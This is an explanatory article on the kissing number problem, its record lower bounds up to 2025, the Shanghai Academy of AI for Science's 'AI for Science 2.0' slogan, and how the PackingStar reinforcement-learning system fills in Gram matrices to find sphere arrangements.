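# PackingStar and the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science's claim of "AI for Science 2.0"

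## The kissing number problem and its records up to 2025

In February 2026 the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science, founded in 2023, announced with Peking University and Fudan University that an AI system called PackingStar had set new records in the kissing number problem, an old question about how many equal spheres can touch one sphere. The institute presented the work as a new way of doing research, with AI as a partner to scientists and not only a calculating tool. *Finding Kissing Numbers with Game-theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Tao et al., 2025) describes the system and its main results, which are in 25 to 31 dimensions. The significance of these records depends on what people had already achieved and how much of that work they had already done with computers.

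### The problem

The kissing number K(n) is the largest number of non-overlapping spheres in n-dimensional space that can all touch a central sphere of the same size. On a line it is 2, with one neighbour on each side. In the plane it is 6, because six pennies fit exactly around a seventh.

In three dimensions the kissing number is 12, but this is not easy to prove. Twelve balls around a central one leave gaps and have room to roll. Cohn, Jiao and colleagues note in *Rigidity of spherical codes* (2011) that the twelve neighbours of a ball in the pyramid stacking can slide continuously to the corners of an icosahedron. A proof must therefore rule out every rearrangement that would gather the gaps into space for a thirteenth ball. Isaac Newton and the astronomer David Gregory are supposed to have disagreed about this at Cambridge in 1694, with Gregory saying a thirteenth ball would fit and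 Newton saying it would not. The story may be apocryphal, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Discover New Way for Spheres to ‘Kiss’* (2025). In 1953, Kurt Schütte and Bartel van der Waerden published the proof that Newton was right.

The problem also makes sense in higher dimensions, because a point in n-dimensional space is a list of n numbers and Pythagoras's rule gives the distance between two such lists. Mathematicians know the exact kissing number for only six dimensions: 2 in dimension 1, 6 in dimension 2, 12 in dimension 3, 24 in dimension 4, 240 in dimension 8 and 196,560 in dimension 24. The proofs for dimensions 8 and 24 date from 1979, and Oleg Musin settled dimension 4 in 2003. *Improved kissing numbers in seventeen through twenty-one dimensions* (Cohn and Li, 2024) lists bounds of 40 and 44 for dimension 5, which is still open.

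### From spheres to a table of cosines

If every sphere has radius 1, the centre of each outer sphere touching the middle one is at distance 2 from the middle sphere's centre, and two outer spheres do not overlap if their centres are at least 2 apart. These three centres form a triangle with two sides of length 2 and a third of at least 2, so the angle at the middle is at least 60 degrees. The cosine of 60 degrees is 1/2, and cosines decrease as angles widen, so K(n) is the largest number of unit vectors (arrows of length 1) in n dimensions such that the cosine of the angle between any two is at most 1/2.

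The table of all these cosines is the Gram matrix of the arrangement. For the six pennies, whose centres form a hexagon, it looks like this, with each arrow labelled by its direction:

| | 0° | 60° | 120° | 180° | 240° | 300° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0°** | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| **60°** | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 | −1/2 |
| **120°** | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 |
| **180°** | −1 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
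| **240°** | −1/2 | −1 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| **300°** | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The 1s on the diagonal are each arrow's cosine with itself. No other entry exceeds 1/2, so the arrangement is valid. As Ganzhinov (2022) notes in *Highly symmetric lines*, one can recover the arrows from the table, apart from turning or reflecting the whole figure. The number of independent rows (the rank) equals the dimension, here 2. A searcher can therefore either move points around in space or build up a table that has the right rank and no entry above 1/2 off the diagonal.

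The off-diagonal values form the cosine set, which for the hexagon is −1, −1/2 and 1/2. An arrangement with a small cosine set is usually very regular. If every cosine is a ratio of integers, as here, the arrangement is rational, and one can check it with exact arithmetic.

The generalized kissing number K(n, α) is the largest number of unit vectors in n dimensions whose pairwise cosines are all at most α. The ordinary kissing number is the case α = 1/2. Ma and colleagues point out that α = 1/3 corresponds to spheres that all touch the same two mutually touching spheres, and α = 1/4 to spheres that all touch the same three. In three dimensions, the balls that touch both members of a touching pair form a ring around it. Seen along the pair's axis, neighbours in the ring must be at least 70.5 degrees apart, the angle whose cosine is 1/3. Five balls fit, so K(2, 1/3) is 5.

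### Lower and upper bounds

Where the exact kissing number is unknown, mathematicians look for lower and upper bounds. An explicit arrangement gives a lower bound. For example, finding 593 suitable vectors in 11 dimensions proves that K(11) is at least 593, and a computer can verify the arrangement by checking all 175,528 pairs of vectors. A "record" in this field is nearly always a new lower bound, which shows that a certain number of spheres fits but not whether more would. *Table of kissing number bounds* (Cohn, 2024) lists the best known bounds for dimensions 1 to 48.

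An upper bound needs a proof that no arrangement can do better. A small case gives the flavour. The sum of all entries of a Gram matrix equals the squared length of the sum of the arrows, so it cannot be negative. Take N arrows whose pairwise cosines are all −1/2 or less. The diagonal contributes N and the other N(N−1) entries contribute at most −N(N−1)/2, and the total stays at zero or above only if N is 3 or less. So at most three arrows can stand that far apart, in any number of dimensions. The upper bounds for kissing numbers come from larger systems of inequalities in the same spirit, which computers optimise. (AI systems have entered this side of the subject too: OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* include better upper bounds for arrangements of this type in high dimensions.)

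The lower and upper bounds are often far apart. In dimension 17, they are 5,730 and 10,978. Experts regard the upper bound as a gross overestimate, but there is still plenty of room for better arrangements.

### Codes and the Leech lattice

Many of the best arrangements come from error-correcting codes. Such a code is a list of words made of 0s and 1s, any two of which differ in many places, so a receiver can recognise a word even if a few digits are wrong. Words that differ in many places correspond to points that are far apart.

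Cohn and Li describe an exact recipe for turning a code into a kissing arrangement. It starts with a code whose words each have eight 1s, with any two words differing in at least eight places. Each word gives 128 vectors, which have 1 or −1 in the positions of the word's eight 1s, 0 everywhere else, and an even number of minus signs. Every vector has squared length 8, so the kissing condition is that the product of any two different vectors (multiply matching coordinates and add) is at most 4. Vectors from different words meet this condition because the words share at most four 1s. Vectors from the same word differ in sign in at least two places, so their product is at most 6 − 2 = 4. One can also add all vectors with two entries of ±2 and zeros elsewhere. In 16 dimensions, a code of 30 words yields 3,840 vectors of the first type, and there are 480 of the second. The total of 4,320 is the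 largest known in that dimension.

In 24 dimensions the same recipe, with a code of 759 words, yields 98,256 vectors. Another 98,304 vectors, each with one entry of size 3/2 and twenty-three of size 1/2, fit among them. Together, these 196,560 vectors are the shortest vectors of the Leech lattice, an exceptionally dense, repeating grid of points that John Leech constructed in 1967. The cosine of the angle between any two distinct vectors is −1, ±1/2, ±1/4 or 0. Mathematicians proved in 1979 that no kissing arrangement in 24 dimensions has more vectors.

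Slices of the Leech lattice also gave the best known arrangements in dimensions 17 to 23, and nobody improved on any of them for more than half a century. The records in the dimensions just above 24 also relied on the lattice, but as a building block for larger arrangements.

### Adjusted codes and lifted lattices, 1971 to 2017

In 1971 Leech and Neil Sloane used codes to build a record arrangement of 1,130 spheres in dimension 13, with cosines that were all rational. Victor Zinoviev and Thomas Ericson raised the record to 1,154 in 1999. According to Ma and colleagues, the new arrangement comes from slightly shifting some of the spheres in the older one, which makes some of the cosines irrational. MathWorld's *Kissing Number* also credits the 1999 work with the bound of 1,606 in dimension 14, up from 1,582 in a table that Scientific American printed in February 1992. Lin (2026) recounts in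 *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 32–35 and 37–39* that Yves Edel, Eric Rains and Sloane used binary codes in 1998 to set records in dimensions 32 to 128.

Until 2011, the records for dimensions 25 to 31 dated from 1982 and came from laminated lattices, which stack lower-dimensional lattices in layers. In 2011, Cohn and colleagues noticed that individual spheres in these arrangements could move while their neighbours stayed put, and they replaced the arrangements with a different construction. *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (Takhanov and Yun, 2026) calls this construction Leech lifting. Every later record in this range has used it.

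In 24 + k dimensions, the construction starts with the 196,560 Leech vectors, with zeros in the k new coordinates. It chooses a set S of Leech vectors that are unusually far apart, with pairwise cosines of at most 1/4, and a set T of unit vectors in the k new dimensions, with pairwise cosines of at most −1/2. By the calculation above, T has at most three members, and if it has three, they form an equilateral triangle. The construction then replaces each vector x in S with one vector for every t in T, made by joining √(2/3) times x to √(1/3) times t.

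The new vectors have length 1 and still satisfy the rule. Two that share the same x have a cosine of at most 2/3 − 1/6 = 1/2. Two that share the same t have a cosine of at most 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 = 1/2. A lifted vector and one that stayed flat have a cosine of at most about 0.41, which is below the limit. The construction therefore replaces each vector in S with two or three. It can be repeated with further sets, provided that S₁, S₂ and so on do not overlap and that the groups T₁, T₂ and so on together form a valid kissing arrangement in k dimensions. The total is 196,560 plus (|Tᵢ| − 1) × |Sᵢ| for every set used, where the bars mean "number of members".

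Dimension 25 adds just one new direction, so T consists of "up" and "down", and the total is 196,560 + |S|. The aim is therefore to make S as large as possible. Cohn and colleagues found a set of 480 with a program that went through the Leech vectors in a chosen order and kept each one that fitted. The order matters a great deal. In *Improved Lower Bounds for Kissing Numbers in Dimensions 25 Through 31* (2016, published in a journal in 2017), Kallal, Kan and Wang found that random orders give sets of about 238. They got 488 with simulated annealing, a search method that adds and removes vectors at random and accepts fewer and fewer losses as it goes on. They then applied random symmetries of the Leech lattice to make 51 non-overlapping sets, 24 of which had the full 488 vectors.

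| Dimension | Cohn and colleagues, 2011 | Kallal and colleagues, 2016 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 197,040 | 197,048 | 8 |
| 26 | 198,480 | 198,512 | 32 |
| 27 | 199,912 | 199,976 | 64 |
| 28 | 204,188 | 204,368 | 180 |
| 29 | 207,930 | 208,272 | 342 |
| 30 | 219,008 | 219,984 | 976 |
| 31 | 230,872 | 232,874 | 2,002 |

Kallal and colleagues thought their sets were "almost certainly suboptimal" and could see no structure in them. So by 2016 the records in these dimensions already came from computer searches within a framework that people had designed, and the researchers expected a better search to beat their results. Cohn took a similar view of dimensions above 24 when he suggested them to a student in 2022. According to Quanta Magazine, progress there often comes from better computation rather than new ideas.

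### Symmetry and odd signs, 2022 to 2024

The next advances in lower dimensions came from Mikhail Ganzhinov, then a doctoral student at Aalto University in Finland. In July 2022 he published three records: 510 in dimension 10 (from 500), 592 in dimension 11 (from 582) and 1,932 in dimension 14 (from 1,606). He limited his search to very symmetric arrangements, which he built by applying every symmetry in a finite group to a single starting vector and collecting the resulting vectors. If many of the symmetries leave the line through the starting vector unchanged, the collection is small and has few distinct angles, which makes it a promising candidate.

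For dimension 10, Ganzhinov used a group with 25,920 members that acts on five complex dimensions, which count as ten real ones. The group produced one collection of 270 vectors and another of 80. Three suitably rotated copies of the smaller collection fit together with the larger one, giving 270 + 3 × 80 = 510 vectors. The construction extends easily to dimension 11. The 270 vectors and two of the copies stay in the original ten dimensions. Each vector in the third copy is replaced by two, one lifted up and one lifted down into the new dimension, which makes 160. Adding the two poles gives 270 + 160 + 160 + 2 = 592.

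Anqi Li began her work on dimensions 17 to 21 as an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in a class project for Henry Cohn. In the code recipe above, the number of minus signs is always even, and Li asked what would happen if it were odd. Cohn had not expected the change to matter. It leaves the number of vectors the same but opens holes in the arrangement.

Dimension 19 shows why. Consider a vector of squared length 8 whose 19 coordinates are all equal, about 0.65 each. Against an even-signed vector with no minus signs at all, its product is 8 × 0.65, or about 5.2, well over the limit of 4. An odd-signed vector has at least one minus sign, so the product is at most (7 − 1) × 0.65, about 3.9, and the new vector fits. Changing its signs according to a second code gives many more that fit, 1,024 of them in this dimension. Cohn and Li raised the bounds as follows:

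| Dimension | Leech, 1967 | Cohn and Li, 2024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 5,346 | 5,730 | 384 |
| 18 | 7,398 | 7,654 | 256 |
| 19 | 10,668 | 11,692 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 17,400 | 19,448 | 2,048 |
| 21 | 27,720 | 29,768 | 2,048 |

*A new lower bound for the kissing number in 19 dimensions* (Ho, 2026) has since used a better code to raise the bound in dimension 19 to 11,948. Cohn and Li state that AI played no part in their discovery, and their proof needs no computer. They doubt that their arrangements are the best possible, and value the work for showing that Leech's were not. "We were just stuck," Cohn told Quanta Magazine, so the long lack of progress in these dimensions had told mathematicians little about the true answer.

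### AlphaEvolve and the contest in the press

In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for new algorithms and constructions by writing and revising computer programs. One of its results was an arrangement of 593 spheres in dimension 11, one more than Ganzhinov's 592. Ma and colleagues, who built a competing system, suspect that AlphaEvolve started from Ganzhinov's arrangement and slightly adjusted the coordinates. This is a guess, but a plausible one, because the 592 spheres can shift to make room. They also say the new arrangement has no clear geometric structure, but it still establishes a valid lower bound.

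Five months later, press coverage presented the results as a contest between Ganzhinov and AI. Aalto University marked his doctorate with a press release on 23 October 2025, which the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology (HIIT) republished. HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds* describes him as "besting AI in the process" because he found three new bounds and AI found just one. Popular Science's *Human outsmarts Google DeepMind AI, solving centuries-old ‘kissing problem’* went further and credited the human with two wins out of three.

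The dates do not support this. Ganzhinov's three records had been public since July 2022, almost three years before AlphaEvolve appeared, and his 592 in dimension 11 was the figure AlphaEvolve had to beat. Neither the university nor the magazine reported that AlphaEvolve had tried dimensions 10 and 14. Ganzhinov made a substantial advance in three dimensions, and AlphaEvolve then improved his result in one of them by a single sphere. In the release, Ganzhinov himself called the bound in dimension 11 weak and thought it could go well beyond 600. By the middle of 2026 it stood at 604, a figure that Takhanov and Yun credit to a group of collaborating AI agents.

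### How many advances?

Publicity for PackingStar in February 2026 spoke of only seven advances in fifty years. The record up to the end of 2025 looks like this, counting only new lower bounds:

| Year | Who | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | John Conway and Neil Sloane (laminated lattices) | 25–31 |
| 1998 | Edel, Rains and Sloane | 32 to 128 |
| 1999 | Zinoviev and Ericson | 13, 14 |
| 2011 | Cohn and colleagues | 25–31 |
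| 2016 | Kallal and colleagues | 25–31 |
| 2022 | Ganzhinov | 10, 11, 14 |
| 2024 | Cohn and Li | 17–21 |
| 2025 | AlphaEvolve | 11 |

That makes at least eight works, or seven up to dimension 31. Counting each improved dimension separately, those seven produced 32 new records in 16 dimensions. Neither count includes proofs of exact values, such as Musin's for dimension 4, or new arrangements that only tie a record, such as the third way of placing 40 spheres in dimension 5, which Ferenc Szöllősi found in 2023. Seven is therefore a fair count of publications for the dimensions that get the most attention, but a poor measure of how much had changed. Four of the seven works date from 2016 or later, three of them from 2022 to 2025, so the field was already moving quickly when PackingStar arrived.

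## The institute and the idea of "AI for Science 2.0", 2023 to 2025

PackingStar came from an institute that was little more than two years old and had mainly produced models for weather, biology and materials. The slogan "AI for Science 2.0" was in print by July 2025, almost four months before the first PackingStar paper, and then referred to an online platform.

### The founding

In June 2023 Fudan University opened CFFF (Computing for the Future at Fudan), a cloud computing platform for research. Alibaba Cloud and China Telecom helped build it. Fudan University (2023) described it as the largest of its kind at any Chinese university, with more than a thousand AI processors working in parallel, enough to train models with a hundred billion parameters.

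Qi Yuan, a computer scientist at Fudan, wanted to use this kind of computing power for science. Jiang reported in the People's Daily in 2026 that Qi and colleagues had proposed to Shanghai's leaders that China develop its own large scientific models, inspired by leading projects elsewhere. The city approved the proposal within a week, and the institute existed by September 2023.

The Shanghai Municipal Government's *SAIS builds AI-for-science ecosystem in Shanghai* (2026) names the city and Fudan as the founders and calls the institute a "new R&D institute". In China, such institutes are legally independent research bodies that draw on several sources of money and can hire more freely than a university department. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission included the institute in this category in its report for 2024, and said the commission gives long-term funding to members that take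 on strategic tasks.

Industry was involved from the start. The institute signed a cooperation agreement with Alibaba Cloud on 30 November 2023, according to Fudan University (2023), and a newspaper reporter who visited in August 2024 found its offices on Alibaba's riverside campus in Xuhui. In its description of itself in Fudan University's *Partners*, the institute lists connecting AI companies with venture capital among its tasks, along with basic research. The average age of its staff was 33 in early 2026. About 31 percent came from overseas universities and leading AI laboratories, and 40 percent had engineering experience at large technology companies.

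### Who runs it

Qi Yuan is the institute's director, or president in some English sources. According to SCAI's *QI Yuan (Alan)* (2023), a biography for a conference in Singapore, he earned a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2004, held a tenured post at Purdue University, and worked from 2014 to 2021 at Alibaba and its financial affiliate Ant Group, where he was chief AI scientist. He joined Fudan in 2021 as a chair professor. He also heads the university's Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Incubation Institute, and Fudan University's *人工智能创新与产业研究院博士后校内工作站* (2026) still listed him as the person in charge in January 2026.

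Wu Libo chairs the institute and is assistant president of Fudan (Fudan University, *Fudan Just Launched the Global AI Governance Hub*, 2025). Cheng Yuan is Qi's deputy at both the institute and the Fudan incubation institute.

Qi also founded INF Tech (无限光年), a Shanghai company that sells AI systems to banks and other businesses. INF Tech, Fudan and the institute jointly developed NovaInspire, the platform for which the 2.0 slogan was first used. Qi held a senior position in all three, so praise for the platform from one partner is not independent support for what the others said about it.

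### Talk of a new paradigm, 2022 to 2024

Before the institute existed, Qi described AI mainly as an instrument. At a forum in November 2022, he called it the telescope and microscope of a new era because it lets people see farther and in finer detail. The Xinmin Weekly (2022) article left open whether "AI scientists" would ever discover laws of nature by themselves.

Fudan's leadership was more ambitious by the time the institute was founded. On 7 September 2023 Zhang Renhe, a vice-president of the university, told a technology conference in Shanghai that research had gone through four paradigms and that AI was changing it again. According to Wenhui Daily (2023), he said that AI could strengthen and speed up every stage of research, including forming hypotheses, designing experiments, and collecting and analysing data. His opening example was Fudan's weather model, Fuxi. It had correctly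 forecast that 1 September would be dry, and Fudan had relied on that forecast to hold its first outdoor opening ceremony in twenty years.

So the idea of using AI in every stage of research is as old as the institute. Its mission statement closely follows Zhang Renhe's speech, with the same promise of new hypotheses leading to new substances, materials and mechanisms.

In its first year, the institute built narrower, specialised models. Zhang (2024), who visited the Xuhui office for the Xinmin Evening News, described two families. Fuxi 2.0 made hourly weather forecasts for the next fifteen days, with extra detail for shipping and aviation. Nüwa dealt with DNA and the movement of proteins. The same article quoted an earlier remark by Qi about "today's AI 2.0 era", in which large models generalise better and can approach or exceed human performance in many fields. He was talking about AI as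 a whole, but the "2.0" could easily have been carried over to AI for science.

### The white paper

In 2025 Fudan and the institute published a survey of the whole field, *科学智能白皮书 2025* (the AI for Science White Paper), with the publisher Springer Nature. Researchers at Fudan and the institute wrote the scientific chapters, while Springer Nature supplied data, editorial help and layout. In the opening chapter, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) define AI for science as the combination of AI innovation aimed at scientific research and scientific research driven by AI, which are supposed to stimulate each other. The Chinese term, 科学智能, literally means "science intelligence", which is why the slogan appears in English both as "AI for Science 2.0" and as "Science Intelligence 2.0".

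The chapter relies on an account of the history of science by Jim Gray, a computer scientist at Microsoft. In a talk in January 2007, Gray argued that science had begun with experiment and description, had added theory and then computer simulation, and was now entering a fourth paradigm in which researchers start from huge stores of data. The 2009 book *The Fourth Paradigm* made the scheme famous. Xu and colleagues cite the book and name a weakness in each paradigm. Experiment finds regularities but not the general theory behind them. Theory is hard to test in complex systems, and simulation has to simplify them. Data-intensive science finds correlations but not causes.

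AI is meant to help where these methods struggle. It can search a large space of possible solutions more efficiently and propose better hypotheses. With robots, it can plan and run experiments, adjusting the settings as results come in. For pure mathematics, the chapter cites work from 2021 in which machine learning helped mathematicians find new conjectures and theorems.

"Hypothesis" has a loose meaning in this account. If any promising point in a space of solutions counts as a hypothesis, then so does every candidate arrangement of spheres, and the simulated annealing program that Kallal and colleagues used in 2016 was already generating millions of them. A stricter definition would require a general idea about what good arrangements look like or why they exist.

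Xu and colleagues give conflicting assessments of AI's progress. In their summary of recent advances, they credit AI with an "astonishing" ability to propose hypotheses on its own, design experiments and improve research plans. In their list of open problems, however, they write that AI is still confined to recombining and reasoning over existing knowledge, lacks truly creative thinking, and has yet to really participate in proposing and testing hypotheses. The second assessment is more careful, and it describes as unsolved what the 2.0 slogan would soon promise. It may also have become outdated quickly. In a September 2026 speech, *AGI4S六问”之再思考，人工智能与科学发现，双轮驱动新范式变革*, Zhou (2026) described a proof for the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that ten thousand AI agents had produced in 88 hours. The Clay Mathematics Institute, whose Millennium Prize problems include this one, had not yet confirmed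 the proof. Zhou also stressed that people had led the work and AI had taken part in it, so even this case does not show AI choosing its own problem.

The white paper also suggests remedies, including a closed loop, driven by reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and reward), that would connect experimental design, data analysis and theory. Another is an interface that shows the reasoning behind an AI's hypothesis so that experts can correct it. Mathematics accounted for only 3.6 percent of China's AI papers in 2024 by the white paper's count, compared with 38.9 percent for engineering.

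### NovaInspire and the number 2.0

The slogan was in print by 24 July 2025, when Pandaily's *NovaInspire AI Platform to Debut at WAIC 2025* (2025) reported that the new platform was meant to begin an era called "Science Intelligence 2.0". NovaInspire would support scientists from the first hypothesis to experimental validation. It would offer automated scientific reasoning, a library of open-source models, computing power and secure data sets. It would also link digital experiments with physical ones and give researchers from different fields a place to meet.

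The launch followed on 26 July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. China Daily's *Shanghai university launches AI platform for global scientific collaboration* (2025) quotes Cheng Yuan's explanation there of how the platform should work. A scientist proposes a question, and a large language model identifies the subtasks it involves and the expertise each one needs. The platform then posts the subtasks and recommends them to researchers whose profiles fit, and researchers take on the ones that interest them.

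This service is useful, but in Cheng's example the AI is more like a project coordinator than a fellow scientist, because a person asks the question and other people do the work. The developers called the platform "scientist-centered", and Pandaily summarized their case as saying that it would let researchers concentrate on science and forget about the complexities of running AI. The institute used stronger language about PackingStar in February 2026, describing AI as a partner in research.

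A third use of the number shows how loosely it was used. *无限光年以可信AI全栈能力开启产业智能新范式* (Li 2025), an advertisement for INF Tech that ran on 29 July, presents NovaInspire as the company's own product. In a single sentence, it credits the platform with opening a "2.0 era" of collaborative innovation in AI for science, thanks to the capabilities of Qizhi 2.0, the latest version of INF Tech's computing software.

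In February 2026, *Towards AI4S 2.0* applied the label to a scientific model from outside the institute, the trillion-parameter Intern-S1-Pro, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory had released on 4 February.

### What version 2 adds to version 1

A version 2.0 implies a 1.0. The usual example of the earlier stage is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which does one well-defined job extremely well. In *The Impact of AI for Science on Scientific Research Procedures* (2026), Qi and Zhang, two scholars at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, take AlphaFold2 apart to see who did what. (This Qi is Qi Liping, not the institute's director.)

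AlphaFold2 starts from a protein's amino acid sequence. It searches databases for related sequences and looks for positions that tend to change together over evolution, which suggests that they touch in the folded protein. A neural network turns these clues into coordinates for the atoms and refines them over repeated passes. The developers first trained the network on about 150,000 structures determined by experiment. They then used it to predict structures for some 350,000 further sequences, added the most reliable predictions to the training data and trained it again from scratch.

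People did the rest of the work. Biologists had been trying to compute protein structures since the 1970s. A team of 34 designed AlphaFold2's network, built knowledge of physics and evolution into it, and had it produce a confidence score for each position, which scientists use to decide how far to trust a prediction. AlphaFold2 gives the final shape of a protein but does not explain how the protein folds into it.

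The table compares this division of work with the promises made in 2025 in the white paper and at the NovaInspire launch. The last column gives the equivalent of each stage in the kissing number problem, where experiments and checks are both calculations.

| Stage | AlphaFold2 | The promise of 2025 | In the kissing number problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | People chose it | A scientist asks; AI divides it into subtasks | Which dimension to attack, and under which restrictions |
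| Hypothesis | People built in what they knew about proteins | AI proposes new hypotheses | What kind of arrangement might beat the record |
| Search | The network predicts a structure | AI explores a large space of solutions | Finding vectors that fit together |
| Experiment | None; the network learns from past experiments | AI plans experiments and adjusts them as results arrive | Running the search and changing its settings |
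| Checking | The network scores its own confidence; people interpret the scores | AI helps with validation; experts correct its reasoning | Checking the cosine of every pair |

Only the third row looks much the same in both versions. The new claims are about hypotheses, experiments and checking. The first row is surprising because AI never chooses the question in Cheng's account, so "the whole research process" in the 2025 version begins after a person has chosen it.

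The number of research stages in which AI does substantial work distinguishes the versions better than the word "partner" does. Qi and Zhang already describe AlphaFold2 as a case of AI taking part in research together with people, although they add that the researchers have to play the leading role. If AlphaFold2 counts as a partner, the word doesn't identify anything new in version 2.0.

Others divide the history differently. Qi and Zhang cite a 2024 Chinese article that calls AI-driven research the fifth paradigm, continuing Gray's count. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes three stages. In AI "for" science, AI remains outside the research process. In AI "in" science, which Zhou considers the present stage, it can take part in the whole process or even drive it. In AI "and" science, still to come, each will reshape the other. The institute's 2.0 corresponds roughly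 to Zhou's middle stage, though the white paper's definition of the field already included the mutual influence he assigns to the last. Schemes like these are easy to devise and hard to refute. Fudan's vice-president announced a change of paradigm in 2023, and less than two years later its successor was called 2.0.

### Five statements that evidence can test

Judging whether PackingStar is an example of AI for Science 2.0 requires claims that a paper, its data or later work could show to be false. A new record would not be enough, since ordinary computer searches were already setting records in dimensions 25 to 31 in 2011 and 2016. The 2025 promise implies the following testable claims.

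1. AI did substantial work in more than one stage. If people chose the dimensions, decided what kind of arrangement to look for and checked the results, and the program only searched, then the division of work was the same as in 2016. Dividing a search between several programs does not change this.

2. AI contributed an idea that its designers had not given it. This is the point at which the white paper found AI wanting. The evidence would be a pattern or a method of construction that appears in the output but not in the starting material or in the rules of the search. It is a matter of degree, because every search program has some rules.

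3. The results depended on the AI. A simpler method, such as simulated annealing, should do clearly worse with the same starting material and a similar amount of computing. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell whether the credit belongs to the learning system, to the way people set up the problem or to the size of the computer.

4. People learned something from the results that they could use. This follows from the definition of AI for science as an exchange in both directions. Kallal and colleagues could see no structure in their record sets, which therefore taught mathematicians little beyond a number. Cohn and Li's odd signs came with an explanation that others could build on. An AI partner's arrangements should be more like the second case.

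5. The method works on other problems without people having to redesign it. Qi's argument for an "AI 2.0 era" was that new models generalise better than old ones, and a platform for all the sciences makes sense only if he is right. Success in several dimensions would be weak evidence for this, because Leech lifting already links dimensions 25 to 31 and one good set of Leech vectors can improve several of them at once. A problem with a different structure would be a better test.

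## How PackingStar searches, as published from November 2025

The PackingStar paper appeared in November 2025, and a much longer 2026 revision describes the method in the most detail. PackingStar builds an arrangement by filling in its table of cosines row by row. An agent called the Filler adds rows, and another called the Corrector removes rows that get in the way so that the Filler can fill the gaps again. Both agents learn from how large the table becomes.

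Neither agent is a language model. The Corrector is a neural network with 35.5 million adjustable numbers, while large language models have billions. It uses attention, the technique language models use to relate the words of a text to one another, but it takes in rows of cosines and outputs a probability of keeping each row. The Filler has no neural network. AlphaEvolve, by contrast, uses language models to write programs that construct arrangements. PackingStar writes neither programs nor proofs, and it can only play the game its designers set up. In *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) see this as a general limit of computational searches, which begin from a prescribed representation, such as coordinates or a Gram matrix, whereas open-ended research also has to change the representation when it stops being useful.

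### Finding the allowed cosines

The Filler chooses from a short list of cosines, so PackingStar needs a cosine set before the main search can start. A short list can be enough because the cosines in large arrangements often take only a few values. Ferenc Szöllősi's *A note on five dimensional kissing arrangements* (2023) gives the counts for a well-known arrangement of 40 spheres, which has 780 pairs. The cosine is 0 for 280 pairs, 1/2 for 240, −1/2 for 240 and −1 for 20.

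For most problems, nobody knows the right list in advance. Ma and colleagues look for it with a preliminary simulation that still uses ordinary coordinates. In n dimensions, the simulation takes n − 1 of the spheres already in place and calculates where a new sphere could touch all of them and the central one. It solves n − 1 equations that set the new vector's cosine with each chosen neighbour to 1/2, and one that sets the vector's length to 1. There are at most two solutions, which are mirror images. In three dimensions, they are the hollows on either side of a pair of neighbouring balls.

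Every new sphere creates further places to put the next one, and the number of possible sequences soon becomes far too large to try them all. The simulation therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method made famous by programs that play Go. For each possible next sphere, the program records how often it has tried that sphere (N) and how large the resulting arrangements were on average (Q). It then picks the sphere with the highest value of

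Q + c × √(ln T / N),

where T is the number of visits to the current partial arrangement and c is a constant. A high Q favours spheres that have worked well before. The other term favours spheres that the program has rarely tried, and it shrinks as N grows. When no more spheres fit, the program uses the total to update the averages for every choice that led there.

The aim is to collect the cosines that occur in the resulting arrangements. One can follow the procedure by hand in the plane. A single sphere is enough to start, and each new sphere must go 60 degrees to either side of one already in place. The result is always the hexagon, which gives the cosine set −1, −1/2 and 1/2.

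The simulation favours arrangements in which the outer spheres lock together. Every sphere it adds touches n − 1 others, so in three dimensions it could never produce the icosahedral arrangement, where none of the twelve outer spheres touch one another. The cosine set then limits which arrangements the main search can find. For example, the 1999 record arrangement of 1,154 spheres in dimension 13 has some irrational cosines, so a search that allows only rational ones cannot find it.

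### A table instead of coordinates

Given a cosine set, the problem is to fill in a Gram matrix. This has two advantages over moving points around, especially in high dimensions. First, each matrix entry has only a few possible values, and if these are fractions, the program can calculate with them exactly. Coordinates can take any value, and tiny rounding errors can make two touching spheres appear to overlap or hide a real overlap. Second, rotating an arrangement changes its coordinates but none of its cosines, so the program doesn't waste time on rotated copies.

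However, not every table with allowed entries describes real vectors. For example, three arrows cannot all point in opposite directions from one another. Their table would have 1s on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else, so its nine entries would add up to 3 − 6 = −3, but the entries of a Gram matrix cannot have a negative sum. The sum must also not be negative after any of the arrows are stretched, shrunk or reversed. Mathematicians call a table that meets this condition positive semidefinite. Its rank must also be at most n, because otherwise the vectors would need more than n dimensions.

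The size of the table limits what PackingStar can search for directly. An arrangement of 500 vectors has 124,750 pairs, which is manageable, but the 196,560 Leech vectors alone have more than 19 billion. For dimensions 25 to 31, PackingStar therefore searches for the sets of Leech vectors that Leech lifting needs, each with only a few hundred members.

### Adding a row

Five settings define a game before it begins: the dimension n, a starting table, a cosine set for the first n entries of each row, a rule for the remaining entries, and an optional constraint. The Filler then adds one vector at a time by adding a row and its matching column to the table.

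While the table has fewer than n rows, each new vector must point in a direction that no combination of the existing ones can produce. Its cosines must come from the set, and the enlarged table must be positive semidefinite, with a rank one higher than before. The first n vectors span the space and form the core of the arrangement. They work like a coordinate system, because any vector is determined by its n cosines with them.

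From then on, a new row must satisfy three conditions:

1. Its cosines with the core vectors come from the allowed set.
2. The vector that these cosines determine has length 1. If A is the core's own table of cosines and g is the list of n new ones, this means that gᵀA⁻¹g = 1.
3. Its cosines with all the other vectors obey the rule for the remaining entries. The rule can be the same cosine set, a different set or simply a limit of 1/2.

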